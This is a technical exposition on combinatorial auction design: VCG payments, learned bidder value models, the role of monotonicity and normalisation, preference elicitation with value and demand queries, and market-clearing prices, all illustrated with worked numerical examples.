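Two versions of the VCG formula that usually agree also give different payments in this example. Brero and colleagues compute the others' best total over all feasible allocations, including those that give items to bidder i. This makes no difference if items may stay unsold, because the others don't care whether bidder i or the seller holds the rest. It matters for the contaminated land because bidder 2's favourite allocation is the one in which bidder 1 takes the land, so bidder 1's payment becomes 0 − 0 = 0. The seller has no deficit, but bidder 1 loses 2. The auction that Brero and colleagues designed avoids this problem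 because it allows unsold items.

### Adding a constant to one bidder's values

Adding a constant c to all of bidder 1's values, including the value of the empty bundle, does not change which allocation is best. Every allocation gives bidder 1 exactly one bundle, which may be empty, so the total value of every allocation rises by c.

The payments don't change either. Bidder 1's payment depends only on what the others get. Any other bidder j pays the difference between the total value the rest could reach without j and the total they actually get. Both totals include bidder 1's value, so the two extra c's cancel.

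The auctioneer can choose the wrong winner if a constant is added to a bidder's reported values for all non-empty bundles while the value of winning nothing stays at zero. Suppose one item is worth 5 to the first bidder and 6 to the second. If the first bidder's report for the item is 2 too high, the auctioneer compares 7 with 6 and gives the item to the first bidder. The efficiency loss is 1/6, or about 17%, and the first bidder pays 6 for an item worth 5 to them.

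A bidder can cause this error without intending to deceive. Brero and colleagues' auction automatically enters a value of zero for every bidder's empty bundle. If the phone company that earns $50 million without a new licence reports its total earnings with licence A, the auctioneer overestimates the licence's value to the company by $50 million. Models can have such offsets too. When Soumalias and colleagues trained one on a simulated bidder's choices at posted prices, its predictions for the chosen bundles were almost exact except for a constant shift.

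Giving every bidder the same offset doesn't solve the problem when there are several items. Suppose bidder 1 values each of two items at 5 and the pair at 10, while bidder 2 values either item at 4 and gains nothing from a second. The best allocation gives both items to bidder 1, for a total of 10, since splitting them yields only 9. If we add 2 to the value of every non-empty bundle for both bidders, these totals become 12 and 13, and the auctioneer splits the items. The offset is counted once for each bidder who wins something, so it favours allocations with more winners.

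### When the values come from a learned model

Brero and colleagues prove that their auction never charges a bidder more than the value they reported for the bundle they win, and never pays out more than it takes in. Both results hold for any learning algorithm, however inaccurate. Weissteiner and colleagues rely on these results when they use monotone-value neural networks in the same auction.

The proofs repeat the two VCG arguments using only the bundles that bidders have valued, plus the empty bundle. The auctioneer can always leave out bidder i and leave that bidder's items unsold, so both inequalities hold whichever bundles the learning algorithm selected for bidders to value. This requires automatically assigning the empty bundle a value of zero, because otherwise the auctioneer might have no way to give a bidder nothing.

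The first guarantee limits the payment to the reported value. It protects truthful bidders from a loss, but a bidder who reports 7 for an item worth 5 can still pay 6.

If the auctioneer chose winners and computed payments from the models' predictions, even truthful bidders could lose money. Suppose an item is worth 5 to bidder 1 and 6 to bidder 2, but the models predict 9 and 7. Bidder 1 would win and pay 7, a loss of 2. Requiring the models to be monotone and normalised wouldn't prevent this, because a prediction of 9 for the item and 0 for nothing satisfies both conditions.

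The seller would still not run a deficit if both terms of the payment formula came from the same models and items could stay unsold. Mixing predictions and reports would remove this guarantee too. If the models predict that the other bidders could reach a total value of 4 without bidder i, but those bidders' reported values for the final allocation add up to 6, the formula gives 4 − 6 = −2 and the seller has to pay bidder i.

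A bad model can also reduce efficiency, and Brero and colleagues bound the damage. Let ã be the allocation that is best according to the models. Suppose each bidder's model is off by at most δ₁ on the bundle in ã and by at most δ₂ on the bundle in the efficient allocation a*. With n bidders, the efficiency loss of ã satisfies

1 − V(ã)/V(a*) ≤ n(δ₁ + δ₂)/V(a*)

The predicted total value of ã is at least as high as that of a*. So if ã's true total value is lower, the models must have overestimated ã, underestimated a* or both, and these errors must add up to at least the true gap. With two bidders, errors of at most 0.5 per bundle and an efficient total value of 20, the loss is at most 2, or 10%. If bidders report truthfully, the bound also applies to the auction's final allocation, because the auctioneer asks about every bundle in ã.

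The assumptions can help here only by making predictions more accurate on the bundles that matter. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A model that overestimates the value of every bundle by 2, including the empty one, has an error of 2 everywhere, but the auctioneer chooses the same allocation as with a perfect model.

Truthful reporting is harder to guarantee, because the VCG argument requires the auctioneer to find the best allocation every time. Nisan and Ronen give the example of a flawed method that always gives a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are truthful, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, and then Bob would want to bid below her.

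Nisan and Ronen also prove that if an auction with VCG-style payments is truthful but sometimes misses the best allocation, it must in some cases deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. Their proof uses monotonicity only because they restrict bidders to monotone values. One step gives a bidder a very high value for a particular bundle. A monotone bidder must then value every bundle that contains it at least as highly, so the proof has to handle those bundles too. Without the restriction, we could raise the value of that one bundle alone, which would simplify the step.

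Brero and colleagues accept that their auction isn't fully truthful and try to make lying unattractive. Because bidders can volunteer values, they don't need to lie to attract a question about a bundle they want. The auctioneer also hides each bidder's questions from the others. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium if truthful reports lead to an efficient allocation and no bidder can influence what the others would achieve without that bidder. Brero and colleagues admit that neither condition holds perfectly, but none of the manipulations they simulated increased a bidder's utility.

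### Clearing prices

Soumalias and colleagues call a list of non-negative item prices "clearing" if, at those prices, some feasible allocation gives each bidder a bundle that maximises their utility and gives the seller the highest possible revenue. Revenue is highest exactly when every item with a positive price is sold.

An allocation that clears the market is efficient. At these prices, no other allocation can give any bidder more utility or the seller more revenue. The utilities and the revenue add up to the total value because the payments cancel, so no other allocation can have a higher total value. This argument doesn't use monotonicity either.

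To search for clearing prices, let Uᵢ(p) be the highest utility that bidder i can get at prices p, and let R(p) be the seller's highest revenue. Soumalias and colleagues minimise

R(p) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(p)

This sum is never below W, the efficient total, because at any prices the bidders could take their efficient bundles and pay the seller, and their utilities and the seller's revenue would then add up to W. The sum equals W exactly when the prices clear the market. It is a convex function of the prices, so small steps downhill lead towards the minimum. Each step raises the price of an item in proportion to its excess demand or lowers it in proportion to its excess supply. Because clearing prices may not exist, the auctioneer raises prices by larger steps than it lowers them, until the models predict that no item will have excess demand.

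Replacing a value function with its closure leaves Uᵢ(p) unchanged at non-negative prices, because any bundle S has a subset that is worth v̄ᵢ(S) under the original function and costs no more than S. W doesn't change either, so the same non-negative prices clear the market for the original values and for their closures, if the seller may keep zero-priced items.

If everything must be sold, non-negative prices can fail to clear the market. Neither bidder wants the contaminated land at a price of zero or more, so it stays unsold. Bidder 1 will take the land if the seller pays at least 2, and bidder 2 will stay out if the seller pays at most 5. Any price from −5 to −2 therefore clears the market, and the VCG payment is −5, the best price in this range for the buyer. The downhill steps would lead to a price in this range if the auctioneer allowed prices below zero.

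We can make the values monotone by adding a large constant K for each item in a bundle. If every item must go to someone, this adds the same amount to every allocation's total, so the best allocation stays the same. With K = 10, the land is worth 8 to bidder 1 and 5 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 wins and pays 5, and subtracting the 10 gives the earlier payment of −5. So when everything must be sold, assuming monotone values amounts to assuming that no item needs a negative price.

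Monotone and normalised values don't guarantee that item prices can clear the market. Suppose bidder 1 will pay up to 3 for two items together and nothing for either alone, while bidder 2 will pay up to 2 for either item and nothing more for a second. The efficient allocation gives both items to bidder 1. But bidder 2 will want to buy an item unless each costs at least 2, and at those prices the pair costs at least 4, which is more than bidder 1 will pay.

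The best-known existence theorem rules out such complements with a condition called "gross substitutes". When the prices of some items rise, a bidder must still be willing to buy any item they wanted whose price hasn't changed. Bidder 1 violates this, because once one item is too expensive to be worth buying, the other is useless. *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) proved existence for firms that hire workers. Besides gross substitutes, it assumed close counterparts of monotonicity and normalisation: an extra worker always adds at least enough output to cover the pay needed to compensate them for doing the job, and a firm with no workers produces nothing.

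Monotonicity is less essential to the theorem than gross substitutes. If the seller may keep items, we can add an imaginary bidder who values every bundle at zero and takes whatever nobody else wants. If everything must be sold, we can add a constant K to each bidder's value for a bundle for every item it contains, with K large enough to make the values monotone. We then apply the theorem and subtract K from each item's price. These prices still clear the market, though some may be negative. This works as long as the bidders' original values satisfy gross substitutes at negative prices too.

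Spectrum licences are often complements, so designers can't rely on these theorems. Soumalias and colleagues simulated 100 auctions in each of four spectrum settings. Their learning-based clock auction found clearing prices in 56%, 26%, 13% and 0% of the auctions in the respective settings, while the ordinary clock auction found them in 3%, 0%, 8% and 0%. In the last setting, a large one modelled on Canada's sale, clearing item prices never exist.

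Prices for whole bundles, set separately for each bidder, can always clear a market. If each bidder's price for every bundle equals the bidder's value for it, every bundle gives the bidder zero utility, so the bidder is content with any bundle. The seller then earns the most from the efficient allocation. Brero and colleagues use this to interpret a learned value model as a list of prices. With n bidders, if each model is off by at most δ₁ on any bundle and by at most δ₂ on the bidder's bundle in the predicted-best allocation, total subsidies of n(δ₁ + δ₂) would be enough for everyone to accept the efficient allocation at those prices.

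If a model isn't normalised and gives the empty bundle a value of 5, the matching price list charges the bidder 5 for winning nothing. The auctioneer can correct this by subtracting 5 from all of that bidder's prices, which doesn't change which bundle the bidder prefers or which allocation earns the seller most.

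## What monotonicity adds to the answer to a value query

If a bidder's values are monotone, each answer to a value query also limits the values of bundles the auctioneer hasn't asked about. The reported value is a lower bound on the value of every bundle that contains the queried bundle and an upper bound on the value of every bundle contained in it. Passing these limits from bundle to bundle is known as bound propagation.

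Suppose Ana, whose values are those in the three-item table, has reported v(100) = 1, v(101) = 3 and v(111) = 4. Normalisation adds v(000) = 0. The auctioneer can then work out these ranges:

| Bundle | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred range | 0 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| True value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

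Bundle 110 contains 100 and is contained in 111, so its value is between 1 and 4. Bundle 101 contains item 3, so item 3 alone is worth at most 3. If the auctioneer next asks about 110 and the bidder answers 1, the upper bound for item 2 alone also falls from 4 to 1.

Without monotonicity, Ana's reports would put no bounds on the values of the four bundles she hasn't valued. Item 3 alone could be worth 50 or −50, whatever she reported for items 1 and 3 together. With monotonicity but not normalisation, the upper bounds would remain, but 010, 001 and 011 would have no lower bound.

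Under monotonicity, the answer to a value query bounds the values only of bundles that contain the queried bundle or are contained in it. For a 49-item bundle in a 98-item auction, there are about 10^15 such bundles, which is roughly four in every 10^15 possible bundles. The full set contains every bundle, but its value is usually a very loose upper bound on the values of small ones.

### Proving that an allocation is best

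Loose bounds can still be enough to find the efficient allocation. Suppose Ben reports 2 for item 2 alone, 2 for the full set and 0 for items 1 and 3 together. These answers determine his whole value function. Every bundle with item 2 lies between 010 and 111, so it is worth 2, and every bundle without item 2 is a subset of 101, so it is worth 0.

There are eight ways to divide all three items between Ana and Ben. Giving Ana items 1 and 3 and Ben item 2 is worth 3 + 2 = 5. Giving Ana only item 3 and Ben the rest is worth at most 3 + 2 = 5. None of the other six divisions can be worth more than 4. The auctioneer has therefore proved that the first division is optimal after six of the fourteen possible answers, and didn't need Ana's answer about item 1 alone. Four of Ana's values are still unknown.

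Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, automated this reasoning, building on a scheme that Conen and Sandholm had proposed a year earlier. They assume that bidders can discard items. For each bidder, the auctioneer stores a lower and an upper bound for every bundle, and it also keeps a list of candidate allocations. It then repeats four steps:

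1. Choose a bidder and a bundle, and ask for the value.
2. Update the bounds of all the bundles that contain this one or lie inside it.
3. Delete any candidate whose highest possible total is no greater than the lowest possible total of another remaining candidate.
4. Stop if only one candidate remains, or if the auctioneer knows the exact total of every remaining candidate.

Monotonicity also lets the auctioneer ignore allocations that leave items unsold. With two bidders and ten items, this reduces the number of candidate allocations from 59,049 to 1,024.

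Asking questions in random order is inefficient because the auctioneer must continue until it has every answer it needs. If a proof requires 100 particular answers out of 2,046, a random order reaches the last of them after about 2,027 questions on average. Hudson and Sandholm do much better by choosing at random only among bundles that the bidder would receive in at least one remaining candidate allocation.

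This restriction can occasionally increase the number of questions. Suppose bidder 2 would pay 100 for everything. In the only two other candidate allocations, bidder 1 gets one of two small bundles and bidder 2 gets the rest, which is worth 50 to him. The auctioneer knows only that each small bundle is worth at most 100 to bidder 1. If she reports a value of 40 for a larger bundle that contains both, monotonicity implies that each small bundle is worth at most 40 to her. Neither allocation can then be worth more than 90, so one answer eliminates both. An auctioneer that may ask only about the small bundles needs two answers. Hudson and Sandholm prove that in such cases the restriction at most doubles the expected number of questions.

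Proving that an allocation is optimal nearly always requires asking each bidder for its value for the full set of items. Unless the auctioneer has an upper bound on that value, giving the bidder everything might be better than any other allocation. With value queries and monotonicity alone, the only way to get this bound is to ask for the value itself. For example, even a regional phone company would have to report what all the licences in the country together are worth to it.

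### How many questions the bounds save

Hudson and Sandholm tested their methods on simulated bidders, averaging each result over ten auctions. To create a value function, they took the bundles in random order and drew each value from the range that the earlier draws allowed, so every function was monotone.

With two bidders and ten items, the restricted random method needed an average of 361 of the 2,046 possible answers, or just under 18%. This share fell as the number of items grew. In auctions with four items, it stayed constant or fell as the number of bidders grew. The unrestricted random method needed almost all of the answers. An apparently cleverer rule, querying the bundle that appears in the most remaining candidates, needed between half and all of them, depending on how it broke ties.

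Two easier kinds of question also reduced bidders' effort. In one, the bidder says which of two bundles is worth more. When a comparison took a tenth as much effort as a value query, alternating between comparisons and value queries reduced the average effort from 361 to 324. In the other, the bidder gives a rough upper or lower bound on a bundle's value and refines it only if the auctioneer asks. With two bidders and eight items, this took 230 units of simulated effort, against 1,020 for working out every value exactly. Adding comparisons reduced the effort to 172.

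These savings are large as percentages, but 361 questions is already about 180 per bidder for only ten items, and Canada's auction had 98 items. The number of possible bundles doubles with each added item, so the number of questions can still grow quickly even if they cover a smaller share of the bundles.

Hudson and Sandholm say that without free disposal by bidders, the auctioneer could still use their framework but would need more queries. If it used only value queries, it would have to ask about every bundle, because the value of any bundle it hadn't asked about could be arbitrarily high. The auctioneer depends less on monotonicity when bidders also compare bundles. If the bar owner says she prefers the pool table alone to the pool table with the piano, the auctioneer can use that ordering to pass bounds from one bundle to the other, even though the ordering contradicts monotonicity.

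An auctioneer can also ask bidders for their whole ordering of bundles. Conen and Sandholm (2002), in *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions*, ask each bidder to list bundles in order of preference, starting with their favourite, and to give their values. The auctioneer examines combinations of these choices from the highest total value down and stops at the first in which no item goes to two bidders.

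Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 8, A at 4 and B at 3, while bidder 2 values them at 9, 1 and 6. The highest total is 17, but it would give both items to both bidders. The next three totals, 14, 13 and 12, also award an item twice. The fifth gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 for a total of 10, which is optimal because the auctioneer has ruled out every higher total.

This method doesn't rely on monotonicity, since the order comes from the bidders' rankings. Conen and Sandholm also prove that the auctioneer can compute the VCG payments without learning any more values. But Hudson and Sandholm consider the ranking questions somewhat unrealistic, because a bidder would probably have to value and sort every bundle to answer them. The savings also shrink as the number of bidders grows, since a larger share of the combinations give some item to more than one bidder.

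### Bundles that do not constrain one another

Monotonicity can't relate two different bundles of the same size, because neither contains the other. This leaves a huge number of values unconstrained.

Suppose a bidder values bundles with fewer than half of the items at 0 and bundles with more than half at 1. Each bundle with exactly half of the items can be worth either 0 or 1, independently of the others, and the value function will still be monotone. An auctioneer that knows the value of every smaller and larger bundle therefore can't infer the value of any of these middle bundles, and querying one doesn't reveal the value of another. There are 252 middle bundles with ten items and about 2.5 × 10^28 with 98.

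The exponential worst case mentioned earlier remains when values are monotone and normalised. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, even with only two bidders, guaranteeing the efficient allocation can require as much communication as describing one bidder's entire value function, which takes 2^m − 1 numbers for m items.

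The proof pairs each value function v with a "dual". If M is the set of all items, the dual value of a bundle S is v(M) − v(M∖S), where M∖S is everything outside S. The dual is monotone and normalised whenever v is. If bidder 1 has v and bidder 2 has its dual, every way of dividing all the items between them has total value v(M). With Ana's values and their dual, for example, all eight divisions have total value 4.

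Suppose two different functions v and w, each paired with its dual, produced the same messages and the same allocation. Each bidder responds only to their own values and the earlier messages, so the auctioneer would also choose this allocation if bidder 1 had v and bidder 2 had the dual of w, or if bidder 1 had w and bidder 2 had the dual of v. The allocation can be optimal in both cases only if v and w differ by the same constant on every bundle. Since both are zero on the empty bundle, the constant is zero and v and w are the same function. Every value function therefore needs its own sequence of messages. Normalisation matters here only because it stops us from counting functions that differ by a constant as different preferences.

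Accepting an imperfect allocation doesn't help much in the worst case. With two bidders, the auctioneer can guarantee half of the highest total value by selling all the items as one lot to the higher bidder, because no bundle is worth more than the full set. Nisan and Segal use the middle bundles to show that guaranteeing more than half can require communicating at least one bit for each middle bundle. With n bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees 1/n of the highest total, and guaranteeing more requires communication exponential in the number of items when n is fixed.

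These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the savings in Hudson and Sandholm's simulations. Nisan and Segal also construct probability distributions for which doing better on average than selling all the items as a single lot takes exponential communication, though they don't claim these distributions are realistic.

### What structure efficient methods need

The auctioneer has to assume more than monotonicity to predict a bundle's value from that of another bundle of the same size. In 2004, two groups of researchers borrowed ideas about such assumptions from the theory of how algorithms learn functions by asking questions.

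*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) treats each item as a yes-or-no feature and each bidder's value function as the function to learn. The auctioneer needs to find only the best division of the items, which is easier than learning the whole function. Suppose a collector would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if any item were missing, and a rival would pay at most $50 for the complete set. No split can be worth more than $100, so the collector should get everything. With 98 items, monotonicity reduces this proof to 100 value queries, because removing more items from a set can't raise its value. The queries are the complete set for each bidder and the 98 sets that lack one item for the collector.

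A short description of each bidder's values isn't enough to make the task easy in general. In one example from Blum and colleagues, 100 items form a ten-by-ten grid. One bidder wants any complete row and the other any complete column, and each values success at 1. Every row shares an item with every column, so the bidders can't both succeed with rows and columns alone. The researchers then flip a coin for each item. The row bidder will also accept the set of all items that came up heads, and the column bidder the set of all items that came up tails.

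Each bidder now has an XOR list of only 11 bundles, but the auctioneer has to find the hidden division. A useful value query to the row bidder must leave out at least one item from every row, since otherwise the auctioneer already knows the answer. The answer is 1 only if all the missing items are tails, which happens with probability at most 1 in 1,024. The same holds for the column bidder, so the auctioneer needs at least 510 value queries on average. For m items in a square grid, the number of queries grows exponentially with √m, even if the auctioneer can also ask demand queries with a price for each item.

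The task becomes easy if every listed bundle is small. Suppose the efficient allocation depends on each of two bidders getting three particular items. If the auctioneer assigns every item by a coin flip, both bidders get what they need with probability 1/64. The chance that none of 300 random divisions achieves this is below 1%, however many items are on sale. The auctioneer asks both bidders to value their share of each division and keeps the division with the highest total value. Monotonicity ensures that the other items each bidder receives don't lower the value of their share. Blum and colleagues show that the number of questions stays polynomial as long as the size of the listed bundles grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items.

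The auctioneer can also succeed with few questions if it already knows one bidder's list and the list is short. For each listed bundle, it asks the other bidder what the remaining items are worth, and it also asks that bidder about the full set. With t listed bundles, this takes t + 1 questions. The other bidder's values can be any monotone function.

*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) allows more powerful demand queries, which use the bidder-specific bundle prices described earlier. The auctioneer derives these prices from its current models of the bidders and proposes a bundle to each bidder. If every bidder accepts, the allocation is efficient. Otherwise, a bidder names a better bundle, and value queries on that bundle and the proposed one reveal an error in the auctioneer's model of that bidder.

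To learn an XOR list, the auctioneer starts with a model that assigns every bundle a value of zero. When the auctioneer finds a bundle that the model undervalues, it tries removing each item in turn and leaves out those whose removal doesn't change the reported value. The remaining bundle must be on the bidder's list because, under monotonicity, an item needed for a given value in a larger bundle is still needed for that value after other items are removed. With t listed bundles and m items, this trimming takes at most tm value queries, and the method needs at most t + 1 tests of the model. For five listed bundles and 98 items, that is at most 490 value queries and six tests, plus a few more value queries to locate the model's errors.

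Other kinds of structure can replace monotonicity. Lahaie and Parkes also learn value functions that are sums of terms, each adding or subtracting an amount if the bundle contains certain items. This works without free disposal because terms can be negative, but it is efficient only if there are few terms. The value function of the bar owner who must keep everything needs six terms.

The auctioneer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of structure a bidder's value function has, as long as the function belongs to one of two classes that are each easy to learn from value queries. Santi et al. (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, prove that the union of two such classes is also easy to learn from value queries.

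### A false proof of optimality

If a bidder's values are not monotone, bound propagation can exclude the best allocation even when everyone answers truthfully. Suppose the bar owner, who must keep everything she wins, competes with a dealer. The dealer values the pool table at 3, the microphones at 6 and the piano at 3 (in hundreds of dollars), and values a bundle at the sum of its items. The auctioneer knows the dealer's values and asks the bar owner about two bundles. She reports 5 for all three items and 2 for the pool table and piano together.

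Assuming monotonicity, the auctioneer concludes that no bundle is worth more than 5 to her and that neither the pool table nor the piano alone is worth more than 2. The table compares the resulting upper bounds on total value with the true totals when the dealer gets every item she doesn't.

| Bar owner's bundle | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
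| Inferred upper bound | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| True total | 12 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The auctioneer stops and gives all three lots to the dealer, for a total value of 12, because every alternative appears to be worth at most 11. But the pool table alone is worth 4 to the bar owner, so giving it to her and the rest to the dealer would have been worth 13. The efficiency loss is 1/13, or about 8%.

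The loss can be larger. In the earlier example, a report of 40 for a large bundle ruled out two candidates, so the best total appeared to be 100. If one of the smaller bundles were really worth 80 to bidder 1, the best total would be 130, and the loss would be 23%.

The auctioneer is unlikely to discover such a mistake. Under Hudson and Sandholm's restricted method, it never asks the bar owner about the pool table alone once it has deleted every candidate in which she gets only that. If it had asked about the pool table first, her answers of 4 for the table and then 2 for the table and piano together would have revealed the contradiction. Lower bounds can fail too. After hearing 4 for the pool table, the auctioneer would assume that the two items together are worth at least 4, when they are worth only 2.

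If a bidder can remove any item at a cost of at most c, a bundle T inside S is worth at most v(S) plus c for each item in S but not in T. An auctioneer that knows c can use this looser bound. With the $50 removal cost used earlier, the bar owner's report of 3.5 for the pool table and piano would cap the pool table alone at 4 instead of 3.5, and the efficient allocation would stay on the list.

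## What demand queries reveal, and why they need a zero point

A value query gives the exact value of one bundle, and monotonicity then limits the values of the bundles that contain it or are contained in it. A demand query gives no exact value, but its answer compares the chosen bundle with every other bundle.

### Differences in value and one absolute bound

Suppose a truthful bidder sees item prices p and chooses bundle x*. If p·x is the total price of bundle x, then

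v(x*) − p·x* ≥ v(x) − p·x for every bundle x.

We can rearrange this as v(x) − v(x*) ≤ p·x − p·x*. Another bundle x may be worth more than the chosen bundle x*, but by no more than the difference in price. The inequality depends only on differences in value, so the bidder would give the same answers if we added 50 to every value, including that of the empty bundle.

Normalisation supplies the missing reference point. The empty bundle costs nothing, so with v(∅) = 0 the inequality becomes

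v(x*) ≥ p·x*.

The chosen bundle is worth at least its price. If the bidder chooses nothing, every bundle is worth at most its price.

Suppose only the pool table and the microphones are on sale. They are worth 4 and 3 to the bar owner separately and 6 together (in hundreds of dollars). She answers three demand queries:

| Price of pool table, microphones | Answer | Implied differences |
|---|---|---|
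| 1, 1 | both | v(both) ≥ v(table) + 1; v(both) ≥ v(mics) + 1; v(both) ≥ v(∅) + 2 |
| 3, 4 | pool table | v(table) ≥ v(∅) + 3; v(mics) ≤ v(table) + 1; v(both) ≤ v(table) + 4 |
| 5, 4 | nothing | v(table) ≤ v(∅) + 5; v(mics) ≤ v(∅) + 4; v(both) ≤ v(∅) + 9 |

With v(∅) = 0, the pool table is worth between 3 and 5. The pair is worth at most 9, and at least 4 because it is worth at least 1 more than the pool table. The microphones are worth at most 4, but these answers don't rule out a value of −50, since a bundle that the bidder never chooses gets only upper bounds. Monotonicity would add a lower bound of 0.

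The single-minded bidders studied by Paul Tosta and colleagues are a simpler case. Each chooses between one bundle and nothing, so every answer compares the bundle's value minus its price with zero. If a bidder accepts the bundle at a price of 6 and rejects it at 9, the bundle is worth at least 6 and at most 9 to that bidder.

Auctioneers can also use the inequality to keep bids in a clock auction's supplementary round consistent with the bidder's earlier choices, as Soumalias and colleagues explain. Because the bar owner chose only the pool table at prices of 3 and 4, her later bid for both items could exceed her bid for the pool table by at most 4. But she could raise this cap by bidding more for the pool table. A round in which she buys nothing gives a fixed cap, because her bid for the empty bundle is always zero.

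### Why a disliked item leaves no trace

If no price is negative, a bidder's answers to demand queries can't reveal that extra items lower a bundle's value, because a bidder with monotone values could have given the same answers. As the discussion of clearing prices showed, a value function v and its monotone closure v̄ give the same maximum utility at such prices, since any bundle S contains a bundle T that is worth v̄(S) under v and costs no more than S. The closure is never below v, so any bundle that is a truthful answer under v is also a truthful answer under v̄.

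If every price is positive, the two functions also have the same best bundles. Suppose S is a best bundle under v̄, and let T be a subset of S with v(T) = v̄(S). If T were smaller than S, it would cost less and give more utility, so S would not be a best bundle. Therefore T = S and v(S) = v̄(S). The closure thus gives the correct value for every bundle the bidder chooses.

In *A characterization of combinatorial demand*, Chambers and Echenique (2016) conclude that any choices that fit some value function also fit a monotone one, so monotonicity has no "additional empirical content". *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for consumers who choose quantities of goods and whose utility is value minus payment.

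Chambers and Echenique also prove that a bidder's answers at all positive prices fit exactly one monotone and normalised value function. The auctioneer could find it from the prices at which the bidder's choice changes. If the pool table costs 1, the bar owner buys both items until the microphones cost more than 2, so the microphones add 2 to the pool table's value. If the microphones cost 10, she buys only the pool table until it costs more than 4, so the pool table is worth 4 and the pair is worth 6.

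A bidder chooses a bundle at some positive prices exactly when it is worth strictly more than every smaller bundle inside it. These are also the bundles an XOR bidder has to list. When the piano is on sale too, the bar owner who must keep everything will choose the microphones and piano together at some prices, but will never choose the pool table and piano together. The auctioneer can't tell whether the piano lowers the pool table's value or merely adds nothing.

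A negative price could reveal the difference. Suppose the pool table costs 1, the microphones cost 10 and the seller pays 1 to anyone who takes the piano. The bar owner gets a utility of 3 from the pool table alone and 2 from the pool table and piano, so she leaves the piano. A bidder with monotone values would take the piano and the payment, because the piano couldn't make her worse off. The auctions that Soumalias and colleagues designed never include this test, because they use only non-negative prices.

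Demand answers can still be inconsistent with every value function. Suppose the bar owner chooses only the microphones when they cost 3 and the pool table costs 1, and only the pool table when the prices are reversed. Her first answer implies that the microphones are worth at least 2 more than the pool table, and her second implies that the pool table is worth at least 2 more than the microphones. These answers violate the law of demand, which requires that when prices change, the bidder's choice does not shift, on balance, towards the items that became more expensive.

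### Ties

A price of zero creates a tie for a bidder who can discard what she doesn't want. If the piano is free and the bar owner has no use for it but can discard it, she is indifferent between the pool table alone and the pool table with the piano, so she may decline the piano. If she must keep everything she wins, she will decline it. Her refusal therefore doesn't show whether she can discard the piano, though accepting it would show that it didn't lower the value of her bundle.

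Ties also limit what the auctioneer learns from a single answer. Chambers and Echenique assume that we see every best bundle at each price, but a real bidder names only one. A value function that sets each bundle's value equal to its price fits any single answer, because every bundle then gives zero utility, so all of them tie for best.

Randomly drawn prices almost never produce ties, but market-clearing prices often do. If two bidders each value an item at 5, only a price of 5 clears the market. At that price both are indifferent, so they might both ask for the item or both decline it.

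### Training a model on demand answers

For their learning-based clock auction, Soumalias and colleagues developed a way to train a value model on these comparisons. For each past query, the auctioneer:

1. finds the bundle x̂ that gives the highest utility at the query's prices according to the model M;
2. compares x̂ with the bidder's answer x*, and moves on if they match;
3. otherwise calculates the loss, [M(x̂) − p·x̂] − [M(x*) − p·x*], which is how much better the model rates its own choice than the bidder's;
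4. adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce this loss.

The auctioneer goes through all the answers many times. Suppose the model's predicted values are 2 for the pool table, 3 for the microphones and 3.5 for the pair. When each item costs 1, the model predicts that the bar owner will buy only the microphones, for a utility of 2. She actually buys both, for which the predicted utility is 1.5. The loss is the difference of 0.5, and the adjustment raises the predicted value of the pair relative to the microphones. The loss disappears once the predicted value of the pair is at least 1 higher than that of the microphones, as her answer implies.

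The total loss is zero exactly when the model satisfies the inequality for every answer and every bundle. Soumalias and colleagues contrast this method with earlier learning-based clock auctions, which used only the fact that a chosen bundle is worth at least its price. Using the extra information requires more computing. To train the models and choose prices, the auctioneer solves about two thousand optimisation problems per bidder in each round, though each takes less than 0.2 seconds. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) uses a similar method to learn participants' preferences in an electricity exchange and choose the next prices.

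If a bidder's answers contradict one another, no model can bring the loss to zero. Soumalias and colleagues therefore propose treating a positive loss as a sign of inconsistent reports. In practice, a positive loss may also mean that training stopped too early or that the network was too small. A truthful bidder who dislikes some items passes the check if the auctioneer asks only demand queries at non-negative prices, because the closure fits all their answers.

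This also limits what a plain network can learn from demand answers. Soumalias and colleagues suggest plain networks for markets without free disposal, and their training method works with them. But if all prices are non-negative, the answers contain no evidence about which items a bidder dislikes, so they can't confirm a plain network's prediction that an item lowers a bundle's value. A monotone model loses nothing, since the monotone closure predicts the same choices at all positive prices.

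### A shift that normalisation does not prevent

The constant shift mentioned earlier appeared when Soumalias and colleagues trained an MVNN on 50 demand answers from a simulated national bidder in an auction modelled on Canada's. If κ is the size of the shift, then for the chosen bundles

M(x) ≈ v(x) + κ

The pattern also held well for 50,000 random bundles and for the bidder's choices at 500 new price lists. The bidder had accepted prices far below the true values, so the model must have learned mainly from comparisons between bundles.

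An MVNN always values the empty bundle at zero, so the shift applies to the bundles the bidder buys but not to the empty bundle. This is consistent with the bidder's answers if the bidder buys something in every query. Adding a positive κ to the value of every non-empty bundle leaves the differences between those bundles unchanged and increases the chosen bundle's advantage over the empty bundle by κ. Every inequality implied by the answers still holds, and the function remains monotone and normalised.

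The bar owner's first two answers fit her true values of 4, 3 and 6, but they also fit 104, 103 and 106. Only her third answer, when she buys nothing, limits how high her values can be. Chambers and Echenique's uniqueness result avoids this problem because it uses her answers at all positive prices, including prices so high that she buys nothing.

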